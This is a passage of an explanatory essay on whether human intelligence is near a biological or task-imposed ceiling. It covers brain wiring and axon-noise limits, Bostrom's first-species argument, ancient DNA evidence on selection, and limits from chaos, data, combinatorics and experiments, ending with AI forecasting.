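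As brains get larger, white matter, the brain's wiring, grows faster than grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies, because the nerve fibres are longer and often thicker. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman found that grey matter volume scales with brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter volume to the power 1.241. If brain volume doubles, grey matter therefore grows 1.98 times and white matter 2.36 times. White matter makes up 9 per cent of the brain of a pygmy marmoset, a monkey small enough to fit in your hand, and about 35 per cent of a human brain.

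Larger brains also have more specialised areas, and their left and right halves differ more in what they do. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this may just compensate for a shortage of long connections, rather than being a sign of intelligence. When neurons that work together are close together, fewer signals need to cross the brain.

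### How Hofman finds a maximum

Hofman extends his two curves to brains larger than any primate's, then subtracts the grey and white matter of the cortex from the volume of the whole brain. This leaves the subcortical volume, which includes the cerebellum and the brain stem. It grows with the brain at first, but white matter takes up an increasing share, and eventually the subcortical volume starts to shrink.

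We can reconstruct the calculation by treating grey matter as a fixed share of the brain, which is nearly true since its exponent is so close to 1. If V is the volume of the brain, the subcortical volume is

S(V) = aV − bV^1.241

where aV is everything except grey matter and bV^1.241 is the white matter. S falls to zero when white matter has used up all the space that grey matter leaves, so that a = bV^0.241. Hofman puts this point at about 8,750 cubic centimetres. S is largest when a little more brain adds exactly as much white matter as it adds space for it, so that a = 1.241bV^0.241. Combining the two conditions removes a and b:

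V at the maximum = 8,750 × 1.241^(−1/0.241) ≈ 3,570 cubic centimetres

Hofman's own figure is 3,575. He rounds it to about 3,500 and concludes that the brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at this size.

The result depends on the curves still holding for a brain two and a half times the size of the largest one used to fit them. The exponent for white matter has a margin of error of ±0.02. If we keep today's human proportions and vary only that exponent within its margin, the maximum ranges from about 3,100 to 4,200.

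Hofman also explicitly assumes that the brain's design stays the same, and he does not exclude new structures or more specialisation. Large brains need not follow the primate plan. An elephant's brain, for example, weighs about five kilograms and has an enormous cerebellum.

The weakest step, though, is the one from volume to processing capacity. The model gives the brain size at which the parts beneath the cortex are largest. Hofman argues that beyond this size a primate would become worse at integrating signals, even though it had more neurons in its cortex. That could be true, but the model's curves describe how much space tissue takes up, not how well it works. At Hofman's maximum, the cortex and its wiring would occupy about 3,200 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,140 in the same model for a human brain today. It would be odd if an animal with nearly three times our cortex had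 gained so little from it that further growth would make its brain work less well. Size is also a poor guide to ability. Einstein's brain, for example, was about 1,290 cubic centimetres, slightly below average (Barras, 2024, *The big brain teaser*).

Other calculations put the best size somewhat lower. In 1984, John Prothero and John Sundsten calculated that the openings through which fibres enter and leave the folds of the cortex would have the greatest total area in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Deeper folding creates more surface but narrows these openings. Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a brain could process per second, given its connections and the speed of its axons. In their model, performance peaks at about twice our present brain volume, and today's brain performs 20 to 30 per cent below that peak.

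Hofman (2001), in *Brain evolution in hominids*, argued that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and he repeated the claim in 2014. That is hard to reconcile with a maximum brain size two to three times our present one, which would put us at only a third to a half of the limit.

The claim makes more sense for performance than for volume. Hofman places modern humans at about two-thirds of his maximum, which leaves room for about 50 per cent more. The figures from Cochrane and colleagues leave room for 25 to 43 per cent more. On both estimates, doubling the brain's size would bring much less than double the performance, and continued growth would eventually reduce it.

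### Keeping signals on time

Returns diminish as a brain gets larger because its signals have farther to travel. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, every distance in it grows by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of 2. A signal that took 10 milliseconds then takes 12.6, unless it travels 1.26 times as fast.

Thicker axons carry signals faster. In an axon without myelin, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so the axon must become 1.26² = 1.59 times as thick to carry signals 1.26 times as fast. In an axon with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to the diameter, so about 1.26 times as thick is enough.

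| When brain volume doubles and delays stay the same | Without myelin | With myelin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an axon | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Diameter | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
| Cross-section | × 2.52 | × 1.59 |
| Volume of one axon | × 3.17 | × 2.00 |
| Volume of all axons, if there are twice as many | × 6.35 | × 4.00 |

Suppose that white matter takes up a third of the brain, that all of it is myelinated axons, and that a brain with twice as many neurons needs twice as many long axons. The white matter then becomes four times as large and fills four-thirds of the old brain's volume. The new brain has only twice the old volume, which leaves two-thirds of the old volume for everything else, the same as before. The wiring has taken up all the extra volume, so there is no room for the additional neurons.

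In real brains, on Hofman's figures, white matter grows 2.36 times when the brain doubles, rather than four times. Larger brains must therefore have longer delays, fewer long connections for each neuron, or some of both. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told Scientific American that axons do thicken as brains get larger, but not by enough to cancel the delay.

A brain can also reserve its thick axons for the most urgent messages. Samuel Wang and colleagues, whose results Hofman discusses, found that the fastest fibres carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds and that large brains keep a select set of these fibres. Long, direct connections do seem to be useful. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Edward Bullmore and colleagues tested 29 healthy people and found that those whose brain areas communicated most directly had the best working memory. The small sample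 leaves the strength of the link very uncertain.

If a brain doubled in volume without compensating changes for the longer distances, its signals would take 26 per cent longer to cross it. The delay would be a real disadvantage when catching a ball, but someone proving a theorem might gladly accept it in exchange for twice as many neurons.

### Noise in thin axons

Thinner axons would save space and energy and let neurons sit closer together. But the way neurons make their signals creates a different problem for thinner axons.

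The surface of an axon contains ion channels, protein valves that open to let charged atoms through. When enough of them open, the voltage changes and opens the channels next to them, which carries the signal along the axon. The channels are so small that the ordinary motion of molecules can open them by accident. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that this rarely matters in a typical axon, because the channel closes before it has let in enough charge to start a signal. In a very thin axon, a single channel opening by accident can start one.

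In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated axons with channels that open at random and concluded that an axon less than about 100 nanometres thick would be unusable, because false signals would drown out real ones. Laughlin later told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. By comparison, Wang and colleagues estimated that the cortex has enough energy for its axons to fire about seven times a second on average.

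Later work suggests that noise disturbs signals even in axons thick enough to work. In 2007, Faisal and Laughlin found that it shifts the timing of signals in thin axons by milliseconds over a few millimetres. Ali Neishabouri and Faisal calculated in 2014 that in axons 200 nanometres thick, noise could account for half of the random variation in how strongly some neurons in the cerebellum respond. These results come from simulations, so they depend on how well the models describe real channels.

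If human axons are similar to those of mice, the brain would gain little from making them thinner. In the mouse cortex, a typical axon without myelin is about 300 nanometres thick, and such axons fill about a third of the grey matter. Thinning them to 200 nanometres would cut their cross-section by 56 per cent, which would free a little under a fifth of the grey matter but slow their signals by 18 per cent.

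But the minimum thickness depends partly on energy. Laughlin compares a channel to a valve with a spring. A stronger spring would stop accidental openings, but the neuron would need more energy to open the valve for a signal. An animal with plenty of food could perhaps have stronger springs, and so thinner axons.

Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit, and told Scientific American that he thinks diminishing returns are more likely. His doubt carries some weight because he is probably the scientist best placed to argue that noise sets a hard limit.

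### Smaller neurons, closer together

The curves for wiring describe how primate brains have scaled so far, but the brains of other animals have scaled differently. When brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of neurons rises by only about 60 per cent, because the neurons get larger. Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most neurons in the primate cortex are hardly larger in bigger brains, so a brain twice the size has about twice as many neurons. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons, the older estimate for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, so a scientist who knew only rodents could easily have calculated that a brain like ours was impossible.

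Some birds pack their neurons more tightly still. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey has in its cortex, though the monkey's brain is more than four times as heavy. These birds' neurons may also use less energy than those of mammals. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured energy use in awake pigeons and found that a pigeon's neuron uses about a third as much glucose as a typical mammal's.

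A human skull could hold about 170 billion neurons instead of 86 billion if they were packed as densely as in a parrot's brain, without increasing the distances between regions. Nobody knows whether that density would work in a brain of 1.4 kilograms. The largest brain in the bird study weighed only about 20 grams, so its axons could be short, and short axons can be thin without much delay. A big brain with bird-like neurons might need so many long, thick axons that it would lose much of the space it had saved.

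Denser arrangements of neurons also seem to evolve very rarely. Kristina Kverková and colleagues (2022) compared reptiles, birds and mammals and found only four major changes in the relation between brain size and number of neurons in more than 300 million years. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist, points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation. Scientific American suggests that the design may therefore have little room left for improvement. But all these animals' circuits are made of neurons, so they may all have stopped at the same local optimum. Birds also show that animals with the same basic circuits can differ greatly in how small their neurons are.

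### How much room each constraint leaves

| Constraint | Room above today's human brain |
|---|---|
| Birth | Very little for a newborn's head without surgery; no fixed limit on growth after birth |
| Food | Each extra brain's worth of tissue costs an adult about 310 kilocalories a day and a five-year-old about 43 per cent more food; heat and blood supply allow at least ten times the size |
| Childhood | No fixed limit; five more years cost nearly 10 per cent of survivors at a yearly death rate of 2 per cent, and half of one per cent at 0.1 per cent |
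| Wiring, with the present design | 2 to 2.6 times the volume, for perhaps 25 to 50 per cent more performance |
| Noise | Axons about a third thinner, freeing a little under a fifth of the grey matter |
| Packing | Up to twice as many neurons in the same volume, if the density found in birds works in a large brain |

We can't multiply these figures together, because they overlap. Packing neurons more tightly would use up some of the scope for thinning axons. The wiring estimates are the best available for a larger brain of the same design, and they put its physical ceiling perhaps 25 to 50 per cent above human performance. The small gap in cortical neurons between chimpanzees and humans suggests that even a 25 per cent improvement might matter a great deal.

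## The case that humans were only the first to cross the threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we have this role because we were first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

His reasoning concerns when in a species' evolution civilization begins, and how intelligent the species is likely to be at that point. It does not involve food, birth or wiring.

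### Slow genes and fast culture

The first-species argument has three premises:

1. Evolution raises intelligence slowly.
2. A species needs a certain minimum of intelligence to start a civilization.
3. Once a civilization has started, culture changes much faster than genes.

If all three are true, a species that reaches the minimum will have cities, books and philosophers before evolution has made it much more intelligent, so its philosophers will belong to a species only just intelligent enough to produce them.

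The minimum in this premise can be a sharp threshold, because people lose knowledge as well as gain it. A slightly less intelligent species, if it invents a little less, might never get beyond stone tools, rather than simply take longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in each generation a group of foragers forgets 5 per cent of its techniques, because an expert dies without an apprentice or an apprentice learns badly, and invents enough new ones to replace 4 per cent. Its knowledge shrinks by 1 per cent a generation, until only the techniques that are easy to rediscover remain. If the group invents 6 per cent instead, its knowledge grows by 1 per cent a generation and is more than 50 times as large after 400 generations, or 10,000 years.

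We can also estimate how far past the minimum the species will be when it builds its first cities. Assume, again only for illustration, that evolution raises average intelligence by one standard deviation (SD) every 100,000 years, and that a species takes 10,000 years to get from the threshold to its first cities. Its average will have risen by 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 SD, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale, which is too small a difference to notice between two people.

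Nobody knows how fast intelligence evolved, but the growth of the braincase gives a rough check on the assumed rate. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, fitted a series of straight lines to the braincase volumes of 981 fossil apes, hominins and recent people. Growth was fastest between about 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, when volume rose by about 0.8 per cent every 10,000 years. Growth then slowed to about 0.4 per cent. In a braincase of today's size, those rates would add 0.07 SD and 0.04 SD every 10,000 years. If intelligence grew in step with the braincase, it evolved more slowly than the assumed 0.1 SD every 10,000 years.

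### The threshold and the top

Suppose a species must score at least 100 on some scale of ability to build a civilization. The first species to build one will score a little over 100, whether the best possible brain would score 110 or 10,000. Its members can't tell from being first how much higher a brain could score, just as nobody could have told from the Model T's early success how good cars would become.

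The argument therefore removes a reason for thinking that we are near the top, but it isn't evidence that the top is far away. Bostrom calls us the "stupidest" only in comparison with other species that could have started a civilization, and that would still be true if the most intelligent of them were hardly smarter than we are. We need other evidence, such as the wiring estimates, to find out how much room there is.

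### Only a species that crossed can ask

Our own existence is poor evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on why we see no other civilizations in space, explains that only an intelligent species can ask whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Whether it evolves on every planet or on one in a trillion, everyone who asks will belong to a species in which it did. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way we come to make an observation determines what we see.

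A similar effect makes it unsurprising that humans have no equals on Earth. The first species to start a civilization needs only a few thousand years to spread across the planet, while its nearest rivals may need millions of years to catch up. Its members will almost always find themselves far ahead of every other animal, whether or not they are near the upper limit of intelligence.

The selection effect doesn't explain why we are only just past the threshold, though. A species that had kept its civilization for ten million years could ask the same question, and it might have evolved a long way since that civilization began. We know we are near the beginning of ours because we can date the first farms and cities.

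Other animals give better evidence about how intelligence evolves, as long as they aren't close relatives of ours. Chimpanzees share recent ancestors with us, so we would expect them to be fairly intelligent in any case. But our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long and had a very simple brain. Considerable intelligence must therefore have evolved several times, which is consistent with different lineages slowly approaching a threshold.

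But dolphins and octopuses also show that a civilization needs more than intelligence. Dolphins have no limbs for making complex tools, and even one more intelligent than any human might never light a fire. Octopuses die after breeding, so parents can't teach their young. If a civilization also needs hands, language and a long childhood, a species that starts one will be barely intelligent enough only if intelligence was the last requirement it met. If it met another requirement last, it may already have become far more intelligent than necessary.

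### The long wait before farming

Human prehistory suggests that intelligence did not come last. In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) collected the volumes of 136 *Homo sapiens* braincases from between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago. The volumes averaged 1,458 millilitres, more than today's average, and showed no trend. In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) disagree with DeSilva's group about what happened later, but they also found no trend over this period.

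So people had brains of modern size for nearly 290,000 years without farming. Farming then began in many places within a few thousand years. People were growing cereals in the Middle East by about 11,500 years ago, squash in Mexico by about 10,000 years ago, and maize there by about 9,000. Farmers in China were growing rice and millet in the same period, and people in New Guinea were farming by about 7,000 years ago. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (2014), by Greger Larson and colleagues, lists at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Rising seas had cut the Americas off from Asia by about 11,000 years ago, so the first farmers in Mexico can't have learned from those in the Middle East.

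This timing is the most serious difficulty for Bostrom's claim. Isolated populations on several continents are unlikely to have all evolved past the same threshold within a few thousand years, after such a long time below it. A much better explanation is a change in their surroundings, such as the end of the last ice age about 11,700 years ago. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming had been impossible until then. The ice-age climate was dry and changed sharply from decade to decade, and the air contained too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well.

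If they are right, people may have been intelligent enough to farm long before they did. If our species crossed the threshold 300,000 years ago, then at the assumed rate of 1 SD per 100,000 years it would now be 3 SD above the minimum instead of 0.1, which is too far above to count as barely intelligent enough.

### What changed between two warm periods

Climate can't be the whole explanation, because archaeologists have found no sign of farming from an earlier warm period, which lasted from about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago. That period was slightly longer than the present one has been so far, and *Homo sapiens* lived through all of it with brains as large as those of later people. Something about people or their way of life must have changed before the next warm period.

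One possibility is that there were more people, in closer contact with one another. In the made-up example, a group's inventions might rise from 4 to 6 per cent a generation because its members had become more intelligent or because the group had more neighbours to copy from. In a 2010 study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if a larger population can make up for a lack of individual brilliance.

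Knowledge also accumulates. People at Ohalo, a site by the Sea of Galilee, were gathering and grinding wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, more than ten thousand years before anyone in the region depended on crops. Farmers could build on what their ancestors had learned about harvesting, grinding and storing grain. As far as we can tell, nobody had that knowledge in the earlier warm period.

Both explanations weaken the idea of a fixed minimum. If a large, well-connected population can start a civilization at a level of intelligence where a small, scattered one can't, the minimum depends on how many people there are and what they already know. So we can't say which species is the "stupidest possible" that could start a civilization without also saying how many members it has.

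Bostrom's defenders could reply that the brain improved between the two warm periods without getting any larger. There is some evidence of this. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the brains of our species gradually became rounder, and reached their present range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody has shown that rounder brains think better, but brains clearly went on evolving after their size had levelled off. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. Neanderthals never farmed either, though those from the last ice age had braincases averaging 1,459 millilitres, almost exactly the same as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time.

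The human family tree limits how recent a decisive genetic change could have been. The ancestors of the first farmers in the Middle East, New Guinea and Mexico had mostly separated by about 50,000 years ago, and the ancestors of the first West African farmers had separated from them even earlier. A genetic change that all these people needed for farming must be older than that, unless it happened independently on several continents. So even if such a change occurred, farming began nearly 40,000 years later. At the assumed rate, the first farmers would have been at least 0.4 SD past the threshold.

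The most plausible account combines these explanations. People were probably intelligent enough to farm tens of thousands of years before they did, and they began once the climate was stable and the population was large enough and knew enough about plants. That makes "barely" an exaggeration. But it doesn't make humans any more likely to be near an upper limit, because having to wait for a stable climate isn't evidence of having reached one.

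The long period without growth in brain size is harder for Bostrom to explain. If intelligence was still rising when farming began, we might expect brains to have been growing too. Perhaps foragers had already reached their evolutionary ceiling. In that case, intelligence had stopped rising before civilization began, though possibly far below the physical ceiling.

### Miles and the end of selection

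Like Bostrom, James Miles thinks that culture overtook genes soon after our ancestors became intelligent enough to have it. But in his Philosophy Now article he draws the opposite conclusion, that no intelligent species anywhere will naturally become more intelligent than we are.

Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence, the lower of which applies to all animals without language. He argues that more intelligent primates are better at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small to hold together. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, and groups that small can't support the division of labour and the learning across generations that advanced thought requires. Our ancestors got past this ceiling through language, whose appearance the biologist John Maynard Smith counted as the last of eight major transitions in evolution.

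Miles writes that once shared ideas hold a group together, natural selection has nothing left to act on, and people stop becoming more intelligent. The same should happen to any other species that develops culture, so he expects aliens to be no more intelligent than the cast of *The Kardashians*, even if their technology is far ahead of ours.

If Miles is right that selection stops, all evolved minds would plateau soon after their species developed culture. But that would limit only what evolution produces. A species could still breed, engineer or build something more intelligent than itself, and Miles's argument gives no reason to think it would fail. His wording allows for this possibility, since he says that we are the most intelligent beings the universe can reach "naturally".

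Different species could also stop at different levels. If a species of intelligent dolphins evolved hands only after becoming far more intelligent than we are, it would develop a technological civilization at that higher level. If selection then stopped, it would stay there. Miles's conclusion holds only if every species develops culture at the same level of intelligence, and humans are his only example.

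### What ancient DNA shows about selection

Culture can change which inherited differences matter without ending natural selection. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tested how common such changes have been. They compared DNA from 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East who lived over the past 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 modern people. They looked for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common, by more than migration or chance could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 per cent, and estimated that the true number was at least 3,800. The earlier preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton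 and colleagues, 2024), had covered 8,433 people.

The general claim that selection stopped when culture took over is therefore false. Many of the clearest changes affect immunity and the blood, and selection on these traits became stronger in the Bronze Age than it had been before farming. Akbari and colleagues suggest that new diets, larger populations and life alongside farm animals may be the cause.

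Changes in intelligence are harder to trace because it is affected by thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Akbari and colleagues combined these variants into a genetic score that weights each one by how strongly it is associated with higher results on intelligence tests today. The average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12) over 10,000 years. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and there has been little change since.

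Migration can create a false trend in such a score. When newcomers mix with a local population, thousands of variants become more or less common at once, even if none of them affects survival. Akbari and colleagues found seemingly overwhelming evidence of selection on height, but it disappeared when they corrected for this mixing. The rise in the score for intelligence remained. They also repeated the test for years of schooling, a related trait with more data, using effects that other researchers had measured in East Asians. These effects can't reflect the history of migration into Europe, and the score rose again. When they used effects measured within families, which also avoid this problem, the evidence pointed the same way but was much weaker.

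The rise of 0.74 SD is measured against the spread of the genetic score, which predicts only a small part of the differences in intelligence between people, so it does not mean that people became 11 IQ points more intelligent. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues published a score of this kind that explained about 5 per cent of the variation in test results. A change of 1 SD in such a score corresponds to a change of √0.05, or 0.22 SD, in the results. A rise of 0.74 SD would therefore predict a rise of about 0.17 SD, or 2.5 IQ points. The real change may have been larger if selection also favoured variants that the score misses, or smaller if the variants had weaker effects in the past.

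We also don't know which traits selection favoured. There were no intelligence tests in the Bronze Age, and hardly anyone could read for most of this period. The variants associated with higher test scores and longer schooling overlap heavily with those associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on health and raised the score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues also tried to separate the part of schooling that reflects thinking skills from the part that reflects other traits, such as persistence. They found signs of selection on both but could not tell which mattered more.

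Selection can also reverse direction. In Iceland over the past century, it has lowered the genetic score for schooling. The DNA in this study comes only from West Eurasia, and other parts of the world may have a different history. In The Debrief, Whalen quotes David Reich, one of the researchers, asking whether similar patterns will appear in East Asia, East Africa and the Americas. Reich also accepts that ancient DNA can't reach back to the period he considers most important in human evolution, between one and two million years ago.

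Even with these cautions, the evidence counts against Miles. If the score reflects anything about intelligence, selection was still raising intelligence thousands of years after people had developed language and shared ideas. The evidence also weakens the argument that natural selection had already tuned the mind, which assumes a stable state. The recent levelling-off could mean that people had reached a new evolutionary ceiling suited to life on farms, but a change in living conditions could also explain it. The numbers still fit the first-species argument. A rise of 0.17 SD in 10,000 years is faster than the 0.1 SD in the illustration, but it would still leave us close to where we were when farming began.

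### Whether brains have shrunk

Brain size gives a second test of Miles's premise. If selection on the brain ended when culture arrived, brain size should have faced no strong pressure in either direction. But the 2021 analysis by DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues found that brains began to shrink sharply only about 3,000 years ago, at 50 times the rate of their earlier growth. DeSilva's group suggested that people could manage with smaller brains because they now shared knowledge, stored it in writing and made decisions in groups. They compared this with ants, whose complex societies can favour smaller brains. On this account, selection continued to act on the brain but began to favour brains that used less energy.

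Villmoare and Grabowski objected that the sample could not support such a precise date. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the shrinking supposedly began. The recent skulls also included 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, whose societies had not gone through the change proposed to explain the shrinking. When Villmoare and Grabowski replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, they found no shrinking and concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

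In their 2023 reply, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues pointed out that averaging by century gives a single skull from one century as much weight as several hundred from another. They removed a large collection of skulls of uncertain origin, added others, and still found that brains were 100 to 150 millilitres smaller than in the ice age. They also cited nearly 90 years of earlier measurements from several continents, including a set of more than 14,000 skulls that shows the same decrease.

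DeSilva's group has the better case on whether brains shrank, because many separate collections show that they did. But the date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain, since it still depends on a few dozen skulls from the critical period, scattered across several continents. The explanation based on shared knowledge is weaker still, because it depends on the shrinking starting at about the same time as complex societies.

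Stringer suggests in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?* that smaller bodies may explain part of the loss, although DeSilva's group cites an estimate that they account for only 22 millilitres. Selection may have had little to do with the rest. Akbari and colleagues also tested the variants associated with brain volume and found no sign of selection on them in either direction. Their method could have missed a weak effect, but it detected a rise in the score for intelligence over the same 10,000 years. If both findings are right, brains in West Eurasia shrank while the variants associated with higher test scores became more common.

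## The case that the limit lies in the problems, not in the brain

Some people argue that a far better mind could achieve only slightly more than ours, in which case the limits that birth, food and wiring place on the brain would not matter much. They think human experts are already close to the task ceiling in many fields, because chance, missing data, the size of some problems and the slowness of experiments would hold back any mind. Some of these obstacles would be easier for a better mind to get round than others.

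### Chance and chaos

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest, so each halving of the error in measuring today's weather extends the forecast by less time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day and the next half a day, no amount of precision can ever add more than four days, and that hard limit applies to any mind. If the error instead doubled every two days whatever its size, each halving would add two days and a thousandfold improvement would add twenty, so returns would diminish without reaching a hard limit.

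However, chaos limits prediction more than it limits action. A roof keeps people dry even though nobody can know three weeks ahead whether it will rain.

### Missing data

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limits intelligence whatever the mind is made of. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human experience within days because it could easily get new data by playing another game. Data is harder to get in most of the world, where people who attempt something new usually have to fail several times first. The essay explains Einstein's success the same way, saying that many people knew Maxwell's equations and the puzzling measurements of the speed of light, and that the ideas happened to come together first in his brain.

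Researchers who train language models have put this limit into an equation. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted their models' errors to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text it has learned from, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain for any predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, but only more data can shrink the third. If size stands for thinking and D for observation, as *Limits to Learning* suggests, unlimited thinking still leaves an error that only observation can reduce.

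But the constants describe one way of learning, and other learners can learn far more from the same data. Hoffmann's main model learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a child learns to talk from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer. The child also learns by seeing and touching things, but the gap is still enormous.

Human experts are also far from using all the existing data. PubMed, the main index of medical research, adds more than a million papers a year, and a doctor who read ten every day would read fewer than 4,000 of them. A mind that could read them all might discover a great deal without any new experiments.

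### Problems that explode

A van driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1). A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to find the shortest route. Extra speed helps very little with problems like this, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more deliveries in the same time.

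A better method can achieve much more. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published one that solves the same problem in about 420 million steps (20² × 2²⁰), which would take that computer less than half a second. Each extra delivery still roughly doubles the work, so their method also becomes impractical, but at a larger number of deliveries. If the route doesn't have to be the shortest, computers can find one within a few per cent of the shortest for thousands of stops. A superhuman planner could therefore save a delivery company only a little fuel.

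Codes depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a shortcut would matter a great deal. Late in 2026, the US National Security Agency described discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing*. The AI company Anthropic said it had found a method that quantum computers could use even against codes designed to resist them. The threat is still largely hypothetical, and US agencies said the recent advances posed no immediate and widespread danger. But mathematicians have not proved that these problems lack fast solutions, so how hard they look today depends partly on how clever people have been so far.

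### Slow experiments

Kevin Kelly, in an essay on his blog The Technium, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking hard. Someone has to do experiments, and these give contradictory results that call for more experiments.

Suppose that finding a treatment takes ten year-long experiments, run one after another, and that the scientists think for two months after each. The project takes 140 months. A mind that thought instantly would finish in 120 months, a saving of only 14 per cent. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only four, it would finish in 48 months.

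Slow experiments limit what faster thinking can achieve much more than what better thinking can achieve, but even better thinkers would have to wait for some results. To find out whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75, doctors have to wait 25 years, unless somebody discovers an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

### What a perfect forecaster would gain

Forecasting is the best place to test this view, because forecasters score their predictions against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

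Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has a 70 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent. Seven times in ten the event happens and she scores 0.3² = 0.09, and three times in ten it doesn't and she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Her average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

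p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster's skill. The first part, 0.21 here, is the irreducible error. A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect one, so someone might think a superhuman forecaster would hardly be worth having.

However, the calculation takes the 70 per cent as given, and a better mind might refine it. Suppose that carefully reading documents nobody else has opened would split these events into two equally common groups, one with a 90 per cent chance and the other with a 50 per cent chance. The expected scores are then 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The supposedly irreducible error has fallen by 0.04, four times as much as the other forecaster would gain by moving from 60 to 70 per cent.

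A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Machines can improve forecasting further. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen says its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He thinks AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

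Small advantages can also compound. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if our event happens sells for 60 cents. If a bettor knows the real chance is 70 per cent, her money grows fastest in the long run if she bets a quarter of it each time. It then typically grows by about 2.2 per cent per bet, reaching nearly nine times the starting amount after 100 independent bets. At that rate, about 500 bets would turn $35 into nearly $2 million.

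One of Preseen's developers did turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. We hear about him partly because he won, and he may have been lucky. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Markets correct their prices, so a small advantage runs out, but a doctor who judges risks slightly better than her colleagues can use that advantage to help patients for her whole career.

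### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can "blow past human performance", as it did in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect a high level of unavoidable error, with human performance "essentially near that limit".

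"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

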